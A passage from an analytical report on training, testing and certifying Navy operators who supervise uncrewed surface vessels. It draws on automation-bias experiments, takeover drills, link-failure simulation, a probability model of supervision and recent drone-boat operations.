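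| Link management | Employ data links; establish a satellite connection | The assessor halves the link's capacity without warning. The sailor cuts the video before commands suffer, then states what the vessel will do if contact fails. |
| Diagnosis of faults | Troubleshoot communications, navigation and power | The vessel ignores an order to turn. The sailor finds the cause the assessor has set: a broken link, another station in control or a jammed rudder. |
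| Takeover | Pilot the vehicle; perform mission turnovers | At an unannounced moment late in a watch, the software fails to react to a crossing boat. The sailor takes control and passes at a safe distance. |
| Authority to act | Interpret naval messages; update mission parameters | The sailor receives four requests, two of them outside the orders, and accepts, refuses or refers each one correctly. |

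The first test needs to cover a variety of encounters. Under the collision regulations, a motor vessel normally gives way to another crossing from its starboard side, but it must keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, whichever side it is on. A sailor who has learned only the starboard rule may let the patrolling USV run across a fishing boat's nets. An operator who knows the rules can also recognise when the software has broken one.

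A test of whether sailors know the software's limits must include cases that the software handles well. If the software fails in every case, a sailor who always distrusts it gets full marks. Takeover tests also need such cases, so half of the alarms could involve boats that the software is already avoiding correctly, where the sailor should not take over. The assessor also has to score how well the sailor steers after a takeover, which was often poor in the Trondheim simulator.

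To test link management, the assessor can ask a sailor to mark on the chart where the vessel will be after ten minutes without contact. A vessel travelling at ten knots will have covered about 1.7 nautical miles if it is set to continue, but will have barely moved if it is set to hold position. A sailor who marks the wrong place has probably forgotten the setting.

The Navy's maintenance training should help most with diagnosis, although repairing a radio takes a different skill from working out that the radio is the problem when the boat is five miles away. Carnegie Mellon University has been testing whether sailors who understand related fields, such as programming, make better troubleshooting decisions, even though specialists do not write code on the job.

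Authority is the easiest of the six to overlook, because a sailor can exceed it while operating the vessel flawlessly. The test is especially useful when a USV sails with a larger force and its operator may hear from both a division commander and the destroyer's captain. The Navy's career path places the mission commander qualification in the third sea tour, after about 17 years of service, but a much more junior sailor is likely to be at the controls when an unusual request arrives.

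A single pass is weak evidence for any of these skills, since a sailor who fails one takeover in five will still pass a single test 80% of the time. To be 95% confident that a sailor succeeds at least 90% of the time, an assessor needs 29 passes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. For an 80% standard, 14 are enough. At ten minutes each, 29 trials take almost five hours, which is reasonable for takeover, where failure can kill someone, but probably too long for all six competences.

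### The Royal Navy and civilian shipping

When the Royal Navy introduced uncrewed minehunting boats in the early 2020s, it drew heavily on its existing mine warfare specialists, who already knew how to plan a search and judge a sonar contact but had to learn the new boats. Sailors in the American occupation learn the machine first, and they have to learn a new mission when they move from a mine warfare unit to a patrol squadron. The British approach makes sense while each kind of craft has one main job. The American approach may produce operators who understand the robot better than the sea around it, but it should work better if sailors often change platforms.

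Civilian standards usually focus on the mariner. The international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) dates from 1978 and covers people who serve aboard seagoing ships. For each competence, the STCW Code sets out the required knowledge, the accepted ways of demonstrating the competence and the criteria for judging it. That format would suit USV operators well, but the convention excludes warships and was not written for people working at consoles ashore.

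Other bodies have begun to fill the gap. In 2021, DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical standards for ships, published a competence standard for remote control centre operators and a scheme for certifying them. IMO is reviewing STCW and now has a voluntary code for autonomous ships. Navies don't have to follow any of this, but their USVs sail through the same traffic as civilian ships, and other captains will expect them to behave the same way.

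It is less clear whether operators need a full mariner's background. The navigators in Trondheim did no better than the gamers, but on a short canal crossing they had little chance to use their years of experience with weather, traffic and ships' behaviour.

### What happened to Patriot crews

The record of the US Army's Patriot air defence system is a warning about highly automated equipment. Its software classifies objects in the air and can engage them automatically, while a crew supervises. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile, killing both crew members. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after another false classification. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that campaign hit friendly aircraft.

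John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and studied its failures. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier reports, he argued that the Army had misunderstood how automation changes a crew's job. It had drilled crews in routine procedures, which the machine largely handled, and had not given them enough expertise to recognise when the machine was wrong. He concluded that a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is inadequately trained.

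Hawley's explanation fits a general argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator also gets less practice, because the software does the everyday work. On a USV patrol, the software might handle 99 contacts without help and leave the operator with the hundredth, which is likely to be the most confusing.

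The Patriot accidents had causes besides poor training. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but it also found problems with the system's classification rules and the aircraft's identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. A better link might have prevented the shooting even with the same crew. The crew had about a minute to decide, whereas the operator of a slow, unarmed USV can often stop the vessel and think.

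### The case for shorter courses

Long training is expensive, and the Navy has probably overtrained some operators. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, noted that some naval drones required fully qualified aviators, each of whom took years and about $1 million to train. At the time, there was no empirically validated standard for selecting drone operators. If software flies the aircraft and the operator sets waypoints, the operator may never need much of what a pilot learns.

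A simpler interface can remove whole lessons from crew training. The McCain's helmsmen had to know which of several modes allowed one station to take the steering from another. A console with one clear procedure for transferring control would need less explanation and leave fewer ways to get it wrong. Interlocks also reduce what sailors have to learn, because they don't need to memorise warnings about commands the system blocks.

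The best naval evidence for shorter training comes from an experimental course at Carnegie Mellon University, funded by the Office of Naval Research. Participants spend six weeks learning electrical, mechanical and software basics on eight small robots, then compete in the seventh week. The designers wanted to know whether the course helps sailors learn unfamiliar platforms faster than training on a single system does. *Robotics Training and Competition as Novel Validation for the RxS Rating* (Higashi and Flot, 2024) describes the first group, eight civilians and five sailors. A comparison group with single-system or other "A" school training entered only the competition.

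After the second round, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Prepares Navy Robotics Specialists for the Age of AI* reported that sailors who took the course "significantly outperformed" the comparison group. In one event, participants had a few hours to learn a new ground vehicle, steer it through a tented course and identify objects in its data. The university gives no scores. Its students had also just spent six weeks with similar robots, so some of their advantage may have come from familiarity. The result supports the idea that general training helps sailors learn new machines, but it does not show that seven weeks can prepare someone to supervise a USV in a shipping lane.

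Carnegie Mellon University's *Training for Enlisted Robotics Operator / Maintainers* offers the course to up to 18 people at a time and describes it as three to four times faster than alternatives. If those alternatives take 21 to 28 weeks, they are close to the 29 weeks the Navy's plan allows for both schools. But the university's course cannot replace both schools, because graduates still have to learn a particular boat.

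The general course could still save time over a career. For a sailor who works on four platforms, a seven-week general course saves time overall if it shortens each platform course by more than 1.75 weeks. The saving grows if the Navy replaces its boats every few years, as it seems likely to do.

Hawley's warning applies to how a navy uses the time it saves. Suppose a platform course spends 60 hours on menus and steering and 20 on the software's limits, lost links and takeovers. If a simpler interface halves the first part, the course falls from 80 hours to 50. If the navy instead reaches 50 hours by cutting every lesson in proportion, only 12.5 hours remain for the situations in which the crew must step in, although the new interface has made none of them easier.

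## Which training methods prepare crews for failures

Instructors can prepare trainees for failures by telling them that the software sometimes misses a boat, or by having them run a patrol in which it misses one. Psychologists in Berlin have compared these two approaches in the laboratory since the 2000s. Practice with failures has usually worked better than a warning, but trainees learn less from it than one might hope.

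### Warned or exposed

In 2008 Bahner, Hueper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A software aid detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the trainees heard that the aid could be wrong, but only some received false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about a fifth of all participants still followed a false diagnosis in the test.

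A second experiment used the same kind of task with a different failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), gave 24 engineering students an hour of practice with the aid. Half received only a warning. The other half also met two faults, out of ten, that the aid failed to report. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed a third:

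| Failure during the test | Warned only | Warned and exposed |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault: students who overlooked it | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault: students who overlooked it | 22% | 18% |
| False diagnosis: students who followed it | about 74% | about 74% |

The difference on the first fault is large enough to be convincing (p < 0.01), even with only ten or eleven students in each group. It disappeared on the second fault because the warned students had by then learned from a real failure. People learn a lot from a single failure wherever it happens, so a navy should want it to happen in a simulator.

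Students also learned to guard only against the kind of failure they had practised with. Those who had practised with faults that the aid missed looked at more readings while it was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they were no more sceptical of its diagnoses. In the earlier experiment, false diagnoses made people check diagnoses but did not make them more watchful between alarms. A USV crew therefore needs practice both with boats that the software does not report and with boats that it labels wrongly.

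Both experiments tested people soon after training. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and were tested a week later. Those who had practised only with missed faults were still very prone to accept a false diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of a single early failure on 88 engineering students. A diagnostic aid gave half of them one false diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave everyone a false diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the other 44 (p < 0.03). Nearly all of this difference came from students who worked for only 30 minutes between the two points. In that group, none of the 22 who had seen an early failure followed the false diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who had not. Among students who worked for two hours, the counts were two and three. The researchers found no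 significant effect of session length, and the groups are too small to show whether the protection fades. Students who had seen an early failure also checked more of the necessary readings throughout the session (97% compared with 92%).

Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings showed. An instructor who sees in the log that a trainee opened the camera picture therefore can't assume that the trainee took it in, and has to ask what it showed.

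*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This conclusion is more pessimistic than the experiments suggest, but it is consistent with them if "prevent" means "eliminate", because exposure cut some errors by more than three-quarters and left others unchanged. Navies therefore still need alarms and interlocks, even with well-trained crews.

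### Practising the takeover

After recognising a failure, the operator has to control the vessel. The best recent evidence on practising this comes from research on car drivers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. One group learned only how to use the automation. The second also learned about its limits and the driver's responsibilities. The third had the same lessons as the second, then rehearsed takeovers four times in a simulator, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each one. In the test, drivers worked on arithmetic or memory tasks until the car asked them to take over within 6 or 10 seconds.

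Both better-trained groups took control about 0.8 seconds sooner than the first group. Hands-on practice did not make drivers take control any sooner than that, but only the drivers who had practised stayed significantly closer to the lane's centre than the first group, by 11 centimetres on average. They also reported a lower workload.

Part of that advantage may come from watching the road more. Before the request, the practised drivers looked at the task screen less than the first group and completed fewer tasks than either of the other groups. A supervisor with one vessel can watch it that closely, but a supervisor with three can do so only by giving less attention to other vessels or tasks.

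Another simulator study, *Is text based user manual enough*, gave 30 inexperienced drivers a written, video or interactive guide. The interactive group responded fastest with their hands to unexpected takeover requests but did not look up any sooner. Active practice improved speed in this study and steadiness in the one by Wang and colleagues. Steadiness probably matters more for a USV, because responding 0.8 seconds sooner at 35 knots saves only about 15 metres, while people in the Trondheim simulator who took control in time often steered badly afterwards. A takeover drill should therefore continue until the vessel is safely clear.

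### What a few months without practice do

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. An operator who returns from half a year of other duties may still press the takeover button promptly but then make the wrong turn. If accuracy fades at a steady rate, people lose a quarter of the gain in a little over three months, which is a reasonable interval for a refresher.

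Skills from a short course may fade faster. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students for five hours on a simulated oil-rig rescue with nine boats, helicopters and rig workers. When the students returned after an average of 73 days and worked alone, they had lost about 40% of what they had gained, more than twice the loss the meta-analysis would imply for accuracy over that time. By the third ten-minute mission after returning, though, they scored higher than at the end of training.

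Ordinary watches may not give sailors practice at manual control, so a sailor who supervises USVs every day could still get worse at steering one. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 students, those who still did some of the work themselves improved at controlling the system by hand, but those whose automated aid carried out repairs by itself did not.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that the rules for nuclear reactors require practice and periodic tests, whereas the aviation regulator encouraged practice without measuring it. The reactor approach suits takeovers better, because without required practice and tests, operators who have never needed to take control at sea can't tell whether they have lost the skill.

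### Crews who share vessels

The oil-rig students also worked in 27 teams of three, with each member controlling three of the nine craft. After the break, ten teams restarted together and lost an estimated 93 points on a scale up to 600. In the other 17 teams, each member first ran one ten-minute mission alone, controlling all nine craft. Those teams lost 35 points, a large difference (g = 1.07), though the confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 1.84.

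Arthur and colleagues suggest that the solo mission reminded students of their teammates' jobs as well as their own. The extra ten minutes at the controls may also have helped, regardless of what the students did in that time. Either way, naval crews could use a similar short refresher, with each operator running all the vessels alone in a simulator for ten minutes before a joint watch.

Solo practice cannot replace working as a team. Arthur and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies in which the coordination of three-person drone crews declined within ten weeks. Differences in how members interacted accounted for more of the decline than differences in individual competence.

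In a 2021 experiment, 30 teams of three operated a simulated drone, with an actor playing an autonomous teammate. Some teams practised exchanging information at the right moment, while others learned about the autonomous teammate's shortcomings. When the researchers introduced failures, the teams that had practised exchanging information communicated and performed better. Learning about the shortcomings kept teams' trust steadier, but those teams performed no better than the control group. In Berlin, too, practising a response was more useful than knowing about a weakness.

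These results may not apply directly to naval crews, because none of the experiments tested sailors or ship's officers. Bahner and colleagues, Manzey and colleagues, and Arthur and colleagues tested students, and Wang and colleagues tested new drivers. Experienced crews may notice more failures from the start, but they may also have stronger habits to unlearn.

### How to simulate a bad link

In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a risk analysis by the Dutch maritime institute MARIN, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) treat total loss of the data connection as a critical danger for inland ships. They call for procedures and training for planned and emergency changes of control. Many simulators are badly suited to this training because their connections hardly ever fail. *Bridge simulator as a training platform for future remotely controlled MASS navigators*, which covers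 training with a bridge simulator and scale models on a lake, describes a more reliable connection as an advantage of controlling from the simulator's instructor station. A reliable connection is an advantage for teaching ship handling, but it removes one of the main difficulties of remote control.

Crews can train for data-link failures on a simulator that has a small program between the control station and the simulated vessel to delay or drop messages in both directions. This is better than only blurring the trainee's screen, which still lets orders arrive instantly. Video and orders should share the same limited capacity, so that opening a second camera slows the next order. The vessel must also keep moving during an outage, because pausing it teaches trainees that nothing happens at sea while they wait.

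Message losses in training should come in bursts, as they do at sea, because dropping messages at random almost never produces a ten-second gap. A simple way to simulate bursts is to switch the link between a good state and a blocked state. Each second, a good link has a 0.53% chance of becoming blocked, and a blocked link has a 10% chance of recovering. The link is unusable 5% of the time, in gaps that last ten seconds on average. A two-hour session includes about 36 gaps, around five of which last 20 seconds or more. Using recordings of link losses from the navy's own boats would be better than this simulation.

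A trainee who spends 20 hours on a perfect link learns to assume that the picture is always current and that orders always arrive. At sea, that trainee can mistake a frozen image of empty water for a live one, or blame a mechanical fault when a vessel fails to turn because it never received the order. The trainee also never needs to remember the lost-link setting. Outages in training should come at varying times, and some sessions should have no failure, because trainees start to wait for an outage that comes at the 20-minute mark of every session.

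These recommendations are based on how data links behave. None of the experiments above compared crews trained on a failing link with crews trained on a perfect one.

### BALTOPS 2026 and the exercises in Poland

Large exercises could supply some of the missing evidence, but the public accounts contain very little of it. At BALTOPS 2026, the sailors of Division 32 played the attackers and practiced handling GARCs close to warships, while allied crews learned to spot the boats. Keenan calls the work "invaluable" but does not mention jamming, a lost link or scores for either side. If nobody jammed the boats, that was a missed opportunity, because a real defender would probably try it and both sides would have learned from it.

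The previous year's exercises were similar. *U.S. Navy Unmanned Systems Showcased at NATO Exercises in Poland* (Holloway, 2025) describes how Navy engineers trained American soldiers and Polish forces on the Vesuvius control system during the two-week exercise Arcane Thunder 25, and connected Army and Navy systems through a shared server. At BALTOPS 2025, the engineers supported USV operations, fixed problems and took part in "contested logistics experiments" with Polish special forces. "Contested" suggests enemy interference, but Holloway doesn't report that anyone degraded the links on purpose.

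One of the engineers said the new connections had "dramatically improved situational awareness" for commanders. The article includes no measurements from before or after, so this is the opinion of someone who worked on the system. A list of the problems the engineers fixed, how long the operators took to notice each one, and whether they could have fixed it alone would have been more informative. It would help other crews even if the exercise had gone badly.

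### A three-vessel patrol

A one-hour simulator exercise can test most of these skills. In this example, one operator supervises three USVs, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, each patrolling its own area at 10 knots. A second operator at another console can take one vessel if the first operator hands it over, and a lieutenant acts as mission commander. The crew should already have passed the exercise with one vessel and then with two, much as Massterly's shore centre in Norway built up to its three-vessel trial.

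Before the start, the operator sets Bravo to continue for five minutes after losing contact and then retrace its track. The instructor then runs these events:

| Minutes | Event | Correct response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Alpha's software gives way correctly to a ferry. | Watch, and leave Alpha alone. | Taking control |
| 10–25 | While the operator steers Alpha around a drifting boat by camera, the round-trip delay rises from 0.1 to 3 seconds. | Slow down, reduce the video and order a heading instead of using the joystick. | Still steering by joystick at 3 seconds, or coming within 50 metres of the boat |
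| 25–37 | Bravo's link fails. | Tell the commander and mark where Bravo will be at minute 37. | No mark within two minutes, or one more than half a nautical mile out |
| 30–33 | Charlie's screen shows that collision avoidance is on, but it is off. A tug crosses ahead. | Notice that Charlie is not turning, take control and steer clear. | Passing within 300 metres of the tug |
| 37–45 | Bravo's link returns for five seconds, drops, and then returns for good. | Read Bravo's position, mode and route, cancel any waiting orders, and then send a new plan. | Sending a new plan before reading the report |

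The ferry is there to identify trainees who take control at every opportunity. Charlie's false display is fair only if other evidence contradicts it, so the chart shows Charlie's planned route running straight on, and the tug's range keeps falling. The operator has 60 seconds between the first clear sign of trouble and the last safe moment to turn, because every participant in Trondheim managed to take control in that time. The instructor can shorten this interval as crews improve.

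Bravo tests whether the operator remembers how it is set to respond when the link fails. It continues for five minutes, covering 0.83 nautical miles, then turns back and covers 1.17 in the next seven. It therefore reappears about a third of a nautical mile behind the point where the link failed. An operator who assumes it kept going will look for it two nautical miles ahead of that point.

Charlie's problem arises while Bravo is still missing, so the operator may want to hand Alpha to the second console. Schipper and Hijdra list inadequate handover briefings among the main risks of remote navigation. The assessor can score the briefing on whether it covers Alpha's position, control mode, link delay, nearby traffic and current orders.

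Any event in the failure column fails the run, so a tidy briefing cannot make up for a near-collision. The assessor only deducts points for slower but safe responses and gaps in the briefing. After the run, the assessor asks what Charlie's route and the tug's range had shown, to catch operators who looked at the information without taking it in. This gives the navy evidence of demonstrated competence, not just a completed course, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for certifying remote operators.

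On later runs, the instructor changes the order of the failures and gives each one to a different vessel so that crews don't learn to doubt only Charlie's screen.

The navy could test the exercise by giving half its crews these failures and the other half only a warning, then testing everyone three months later. If exposure helped as much as it did with the first missed fault in Berlin, about ten operators in each group would be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a drop like the one in false diagnoses, from 20% to 5%, would take roughly 66 in each group, or more than a quarter of the US Navy's robotics specialists as of July 2026. The navy could spread the trial over a year or two by introducing the exercise to units in random order, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends for new checking tools. Every crew would eventually receive the training, and those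 still waiting would serve as the comparison.

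## How the link, the crew and the software combine under stress

Takeover drills can raise the share of software errors that an operator corrects, but they can also make the operator too quick to take control of a vessel that is operating correctly. Whether supervision improves a mission depends on both effects and on how good the software already is.

A simple model shows how these trade off. It is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented. Suppose an event arises that calls for a response, such as a fishing boat crossing the path of the patrolling USV:

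| Symbol | Chance that | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | the software handles the event correctly | 0.90 |
| A | the link is up | 0.95 |
| h | the supervisor rescues a software error, if the link is up | 0.60 |
| f | the supervisor spoils a correct action, if the link is up | 0.05 |

The event ends well if the software gets it right and the supervisor does not spoil it, or if the software gets it wrong and the supervisor rescues it. The chance of success is therefore:

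success = a(1 − Af) + (1 − a)Ah

With the values in the table, the success rate is 0.914, compared with 0.90 for the software with no link. In 1,000 events, the supervisor rescues 57 that the software would have failed and spoils about 43 that it would have handled correctly, for a net gain of 14. If the supervisor spoils correct actions twice as often (f = 0.10), the success rate falls to 0.872, which is worse than the vessel would do alone.

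### When supervision helps

Subtracting a from the formula gives the gain from supervision, which is A × [(1 − a)h − af]. This is positive only when:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

If the software is right 90% of the time, the supervisor must be more than nine times as likely to rescue an error as to spoil a correct action for supervision to help. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99, because there are 99 correct actions to spoil for every error to rescue. A crew that improved the success rate before a software upgrade can therefore lower it afterward, even if the crew performs exactly as before. With a = 0.99 and the other values unchanged, success is 0.949 with supervision and 0.99 without it.

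The link's availability does not appear in this condition. A better link makes a helpful supervisor more helpful and a harmful one more harmful. It also adds surprisingly little in this example:

| Change from the original values | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.914 |
| Link always up | 0.915 |
| Software correct 95% of the time | 0.933 |
| Supervisor rescues 80% of errors | 0.933 |
| Supervisor spoils half as many correct actions | 0.936 |

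The link matters so little here because the software performs well when the link is down. It matters much more in teleoperation, where no software takes over when the link drops, so a is zero and the formula reduces to A × h. If a pilot succeeds 90% of the time when the link is up, and the link is up 95% of the time, the overall success rate is 85.5%. Each further percentage point of lost availability lowers that rate by 0.9 points.

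The Trondheim ferry experiment gives a rough guide to h. It put the estimated probability of an adequate takeover at 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. If the software is right 90% of the time, a supervisor with a minute to act can spoil almost 8% of its correct actions before interventions cause more errors than they correct. With 20 seconds, the limit is only about 2%. The experiment gives no figure for f, because its critical events all required a takeover.

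The model also gives every failure equal weight, which is often wrong. Running down a fishing boat is much worse than losing sight of it, because people may die. If a rescued error would have done ten times as much harm as a spoiled action, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.9. A navy could then reasonably accept a supervisor who often interrupts good manoeuvres, if the supervisor also catches the dangerous ones.

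### What the Navy's autonomous miles measure

In 2024 Captain Scot Searles, who managed the US Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, said that prototype vessels had collected nearly 10,000 hours of data in two years and travelled over 100,000 nautical miles under autonomous control. There had been no collision, "real or simulated", according to Naval News' *SAS 2024*.

This is a good record, but collisions are rare and 10,000 hours is not long. With no collisions in that time, the true rate could be as high as three per 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a vessel on a thirty-day patrol would have a 19% chance of a collision.

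The prototypes also had people aboard who could step in. Four of them spent five months in the Pacific in 2023 and early 2024, each sailing for up to 50 days at a time "almost exclusively" in autonomous mode (Navy Times, 2024). Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that onboard safety personnel disabled the vessels 13 times during the exercise.

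Searles counted more than 183 encounters governed by the collision regulations on the same deployment, according to DefenseScoop (2024). If all 13 interventions took place in those encounters and each corrected an error, the software handled about 93% of them correctly. The true share could well be higher, since some interventions probably had other causes. The two counts also may not cover the same vessels, so 93% is a rough figure.

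A count of interventions includes both those that prevented a mistake and those that interrupted the software just before it would have acted correctly. A safety officer who takes control cannot tell whether the software was about to turn, but the Navy could find out afterwards by replaying the recorded sensor data through the software in a simulator. If Searles's "simulated" collisions refer to replays of this kind, none of the 13 interventions prevented a collision, though some may have prevented a breach of the rules.

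We can also learn little about the link from these vessels, because the people who intervened were on board. A remote supervisor would have had to notice the need for the same 13 interventions through a camera.

### When everything gets worse at once

The formula assumes that the link is just as likely to be up when the software errs as when it does not. At sea, the link and the software often fail together. A storm throws spray on the camera and rocks the antenna, and an enemy who jams satellite navigation may also jam the control link.

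Suppose the link is up 95% of the time overall, as before, but only half the time when the software makes a mistake. The link is then always up when the software is right, so the supervisor can wrongly override any correct action but has a chance to fix only half of the mistakes. The success rate falls from 0.914 to 0.885, which is worse than having no link.

Stress can affect the supervisor as well. In the next example, a fifth of events happen in bad conditions, and the averages for all four chances are the same as in the original model:

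| | Calm (80% of events) | Stress (20% of events) |
|---|---|---|
| Software correct (a) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Link up (A) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Errors rescued (h) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correct actions spoiled (f) | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Success with supervision | 0.957 | 0.677 |
| Success without it | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Overall success is 90.1%, so supervision now adds almost no benefit. Nearly two-thirds of the failures occur in the 20% of events that are stressful, where the supervisor does more harm than good. A navy that tested the system mainly in calm weather would see a success rate of about 96% and might conclude that both the crew and the link were worth their cost.

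Stress doesn't always make the supervisor less useful, though. If the software were right only half the time in bad conditions, the required ratio of h to f would be 1, and the same flustered operator would improve the result. Software can easily become this unreliable in unfamiliar situations. It may fail completely on an object unlike anything in its training, while a person with a poor picture can still recognise a life raft. The value of a supervisor in a crisis therefore depends on whether the software or the person gets worse faster, and public trials have not measured this for USVs.

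Even an experienced force can make serious errors under pressure. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, the military said, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Inquisitr's *Pentagon to retire term 'friendly fire' after F-16 pilot ejects near Hormuz* (2026) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described a "highly dynamic operating environment" after several Iranian drone and missile threats. CENTCOM's assessment was preliminary, and the cause could be a person, a sensor, a data link or some combination of them.

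The model also assumes that the software works equally well without the link, which may not be true if it relies on weather warnings or on radar tracks from the destroyer. Suppose the software handles 90% of events correctly with outside data and 70% without. Even with the clumsier supervisor, who spoils 10% of correct actions, a link that is up 95% of the time gives a success rate of 0.862, compared with 0.70 with no link. Sending the data but telling the supervisor not to intervene would raise the rate to 0.89.

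The worst common cause of failure may be the loss of the ship that controls the vessels. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises this problem in connection with the Roosevelt strike group's deployment. If one missile disables the destroyer in the earlier example, the USV loses its link, its supervisor, its maintainers and perhaps its fuel supply. Another ship can take over only if the navy has already given it a compatible control station, a trained operator and authority over the vessel.

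### Remote control in the Black Sea

Combat provides the stress that most trials lack, but the public evidence rarely shows how a boat was controlled. That evidence is clearest for Ukraine. In August 2025, a Reuters story published by Dawn described Ukraine's sea drones as "primarily remote-controlled". For such boats, success is close to A × h, so it depends heavily on both the link and the pilot. Russia's copies had trouble after SpaceX refused them service, which is consistent with this dependence on the link.

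The link and pilots were only partly responsible for the campaign's success. The boats cost close to $250,000 each, so Ukraine could afford to lose many. They also had short distances to cover, and their targets were large ships or fixed structures such as the Kerch Bridge. The attack in Benghazi in November 2026 was much farther from home. A satellite image in Altman's article shows that it sank the corvette Merkury at its berth, but it is not publicly known who steered the boats or over what link.

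### Three boats at Bandar Abbas

American forces first attacked with modern drone boats on 12 July 2026. Three Corsairs hit the port at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the strait, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). Altman (2026), in *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time*, identifies one target as what looks like a small Ghadir-class submarine on the dock.

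CENTCOM did not disclose how the boats were controlled. *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the 25-second official video as showing the boats "independently approaching" the base. The phrase could mean that they steered themselves or only that they approached separately.

Some of the video comes from a Corsair's own camera during the final approach. That boat then blew up, so it almost certainly sent the footage over a working link shortly before impact. An operator could therefore have watched the approach and perhaps corrected it, though the video can't show whether anyone did.

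The job may have needed little correction, because a submarine on a dock does not move and a boat can reach a known position by itself if its navigation works. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* notes that Iran had apparently not deployed harbour defences against such boats. It also reports that the Corsair's software can operate without communications or satellite navigation, but there is no evidence that the boats had to do so that night.

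It is unclear whose crews ran the attack. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that CENTCOM ran it directly, whereas Altman attributes it to Task Force 59. If Altman is right, the crews had used Corsairs in the region for less than four months, which would suggest that a simple attack does not require long experience with the boat.

Three hits are also weak evidence of reliability. CENTCOM's statement counts the boats that hit, so it would omit any that broke down on the way. Even if CENTCOM launched only three boats, three hits are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* notes that the video ends without a damage assessment, so the damage is uncertain too.

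An older American attempt had mixed results. In August 1944 the Navy used 54 radio-controlled "Apex" boats, each carrying four tons of explosive, to clear obstacles off the beaches of southern France. Operators on 27 control vessels had two days of drills. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the boats blasted paths through the obstacles at one group of beaches, though one boat caused heavy casualties on an American vessel. At another group most of the boats malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly ships. If all the operators had the same drills, training alone cannot explain why the results differed between the two groups of beaches.

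### The rescues

The first official statements about the rescue of the Apache crew in June 2026 left out details that are now known. Military officials told US media that an operator was piloting the Corsair remotely, according to Beattie (2026) in *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. So a person and a working link seem to have played a direct part, but the operator may have steered only the last hundred metres, after the software had brought the boat to the area.

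*U.S. F-16 goes down near Hormuz, pilot rescued by drone boat* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) reports that the rescue of the F-16 pilot in December was the second by a Corsair. A US official said the pilot was not in the water for long. How the boat was controlled has not been made public. The crew may not have used the same method as in June, since they had six more months of practice and the software may have changed.

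| Case | Control | What else helped | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine in the Black Sea | Mostly remote | Cheap boats, short distances | How often links failed near the target |
| Bandar Abbas, July 2026 | Undisclosed; at least one boat sent video | Fixed target, apparently weak defences | Whether anyone steered |
| Apache rescue, June 2026 | An operator at a distance | A boat already nearby | How much the software did |
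| F-16 rescue, December 2026 | Undisclosed | A short time in the water | Almost everything about the link and crew |

The only cases with reasonably good evidence involve remote control, so the combat record gives little support to the idea that links and operators no longer matter. Evidence about failures is even scarcer, because navies seldom announce them.

### Getting the boat there

These probabilities matter only if a boat is in the right place with a working engine. At a defence forum in California on 5 December 2026, Admiral Caudle said the Navy has worked out its ideas for using uncrewed systems, but the briefing slides never show how a boat covers "that last half a mile" or how the Navy keeps it working there for months.

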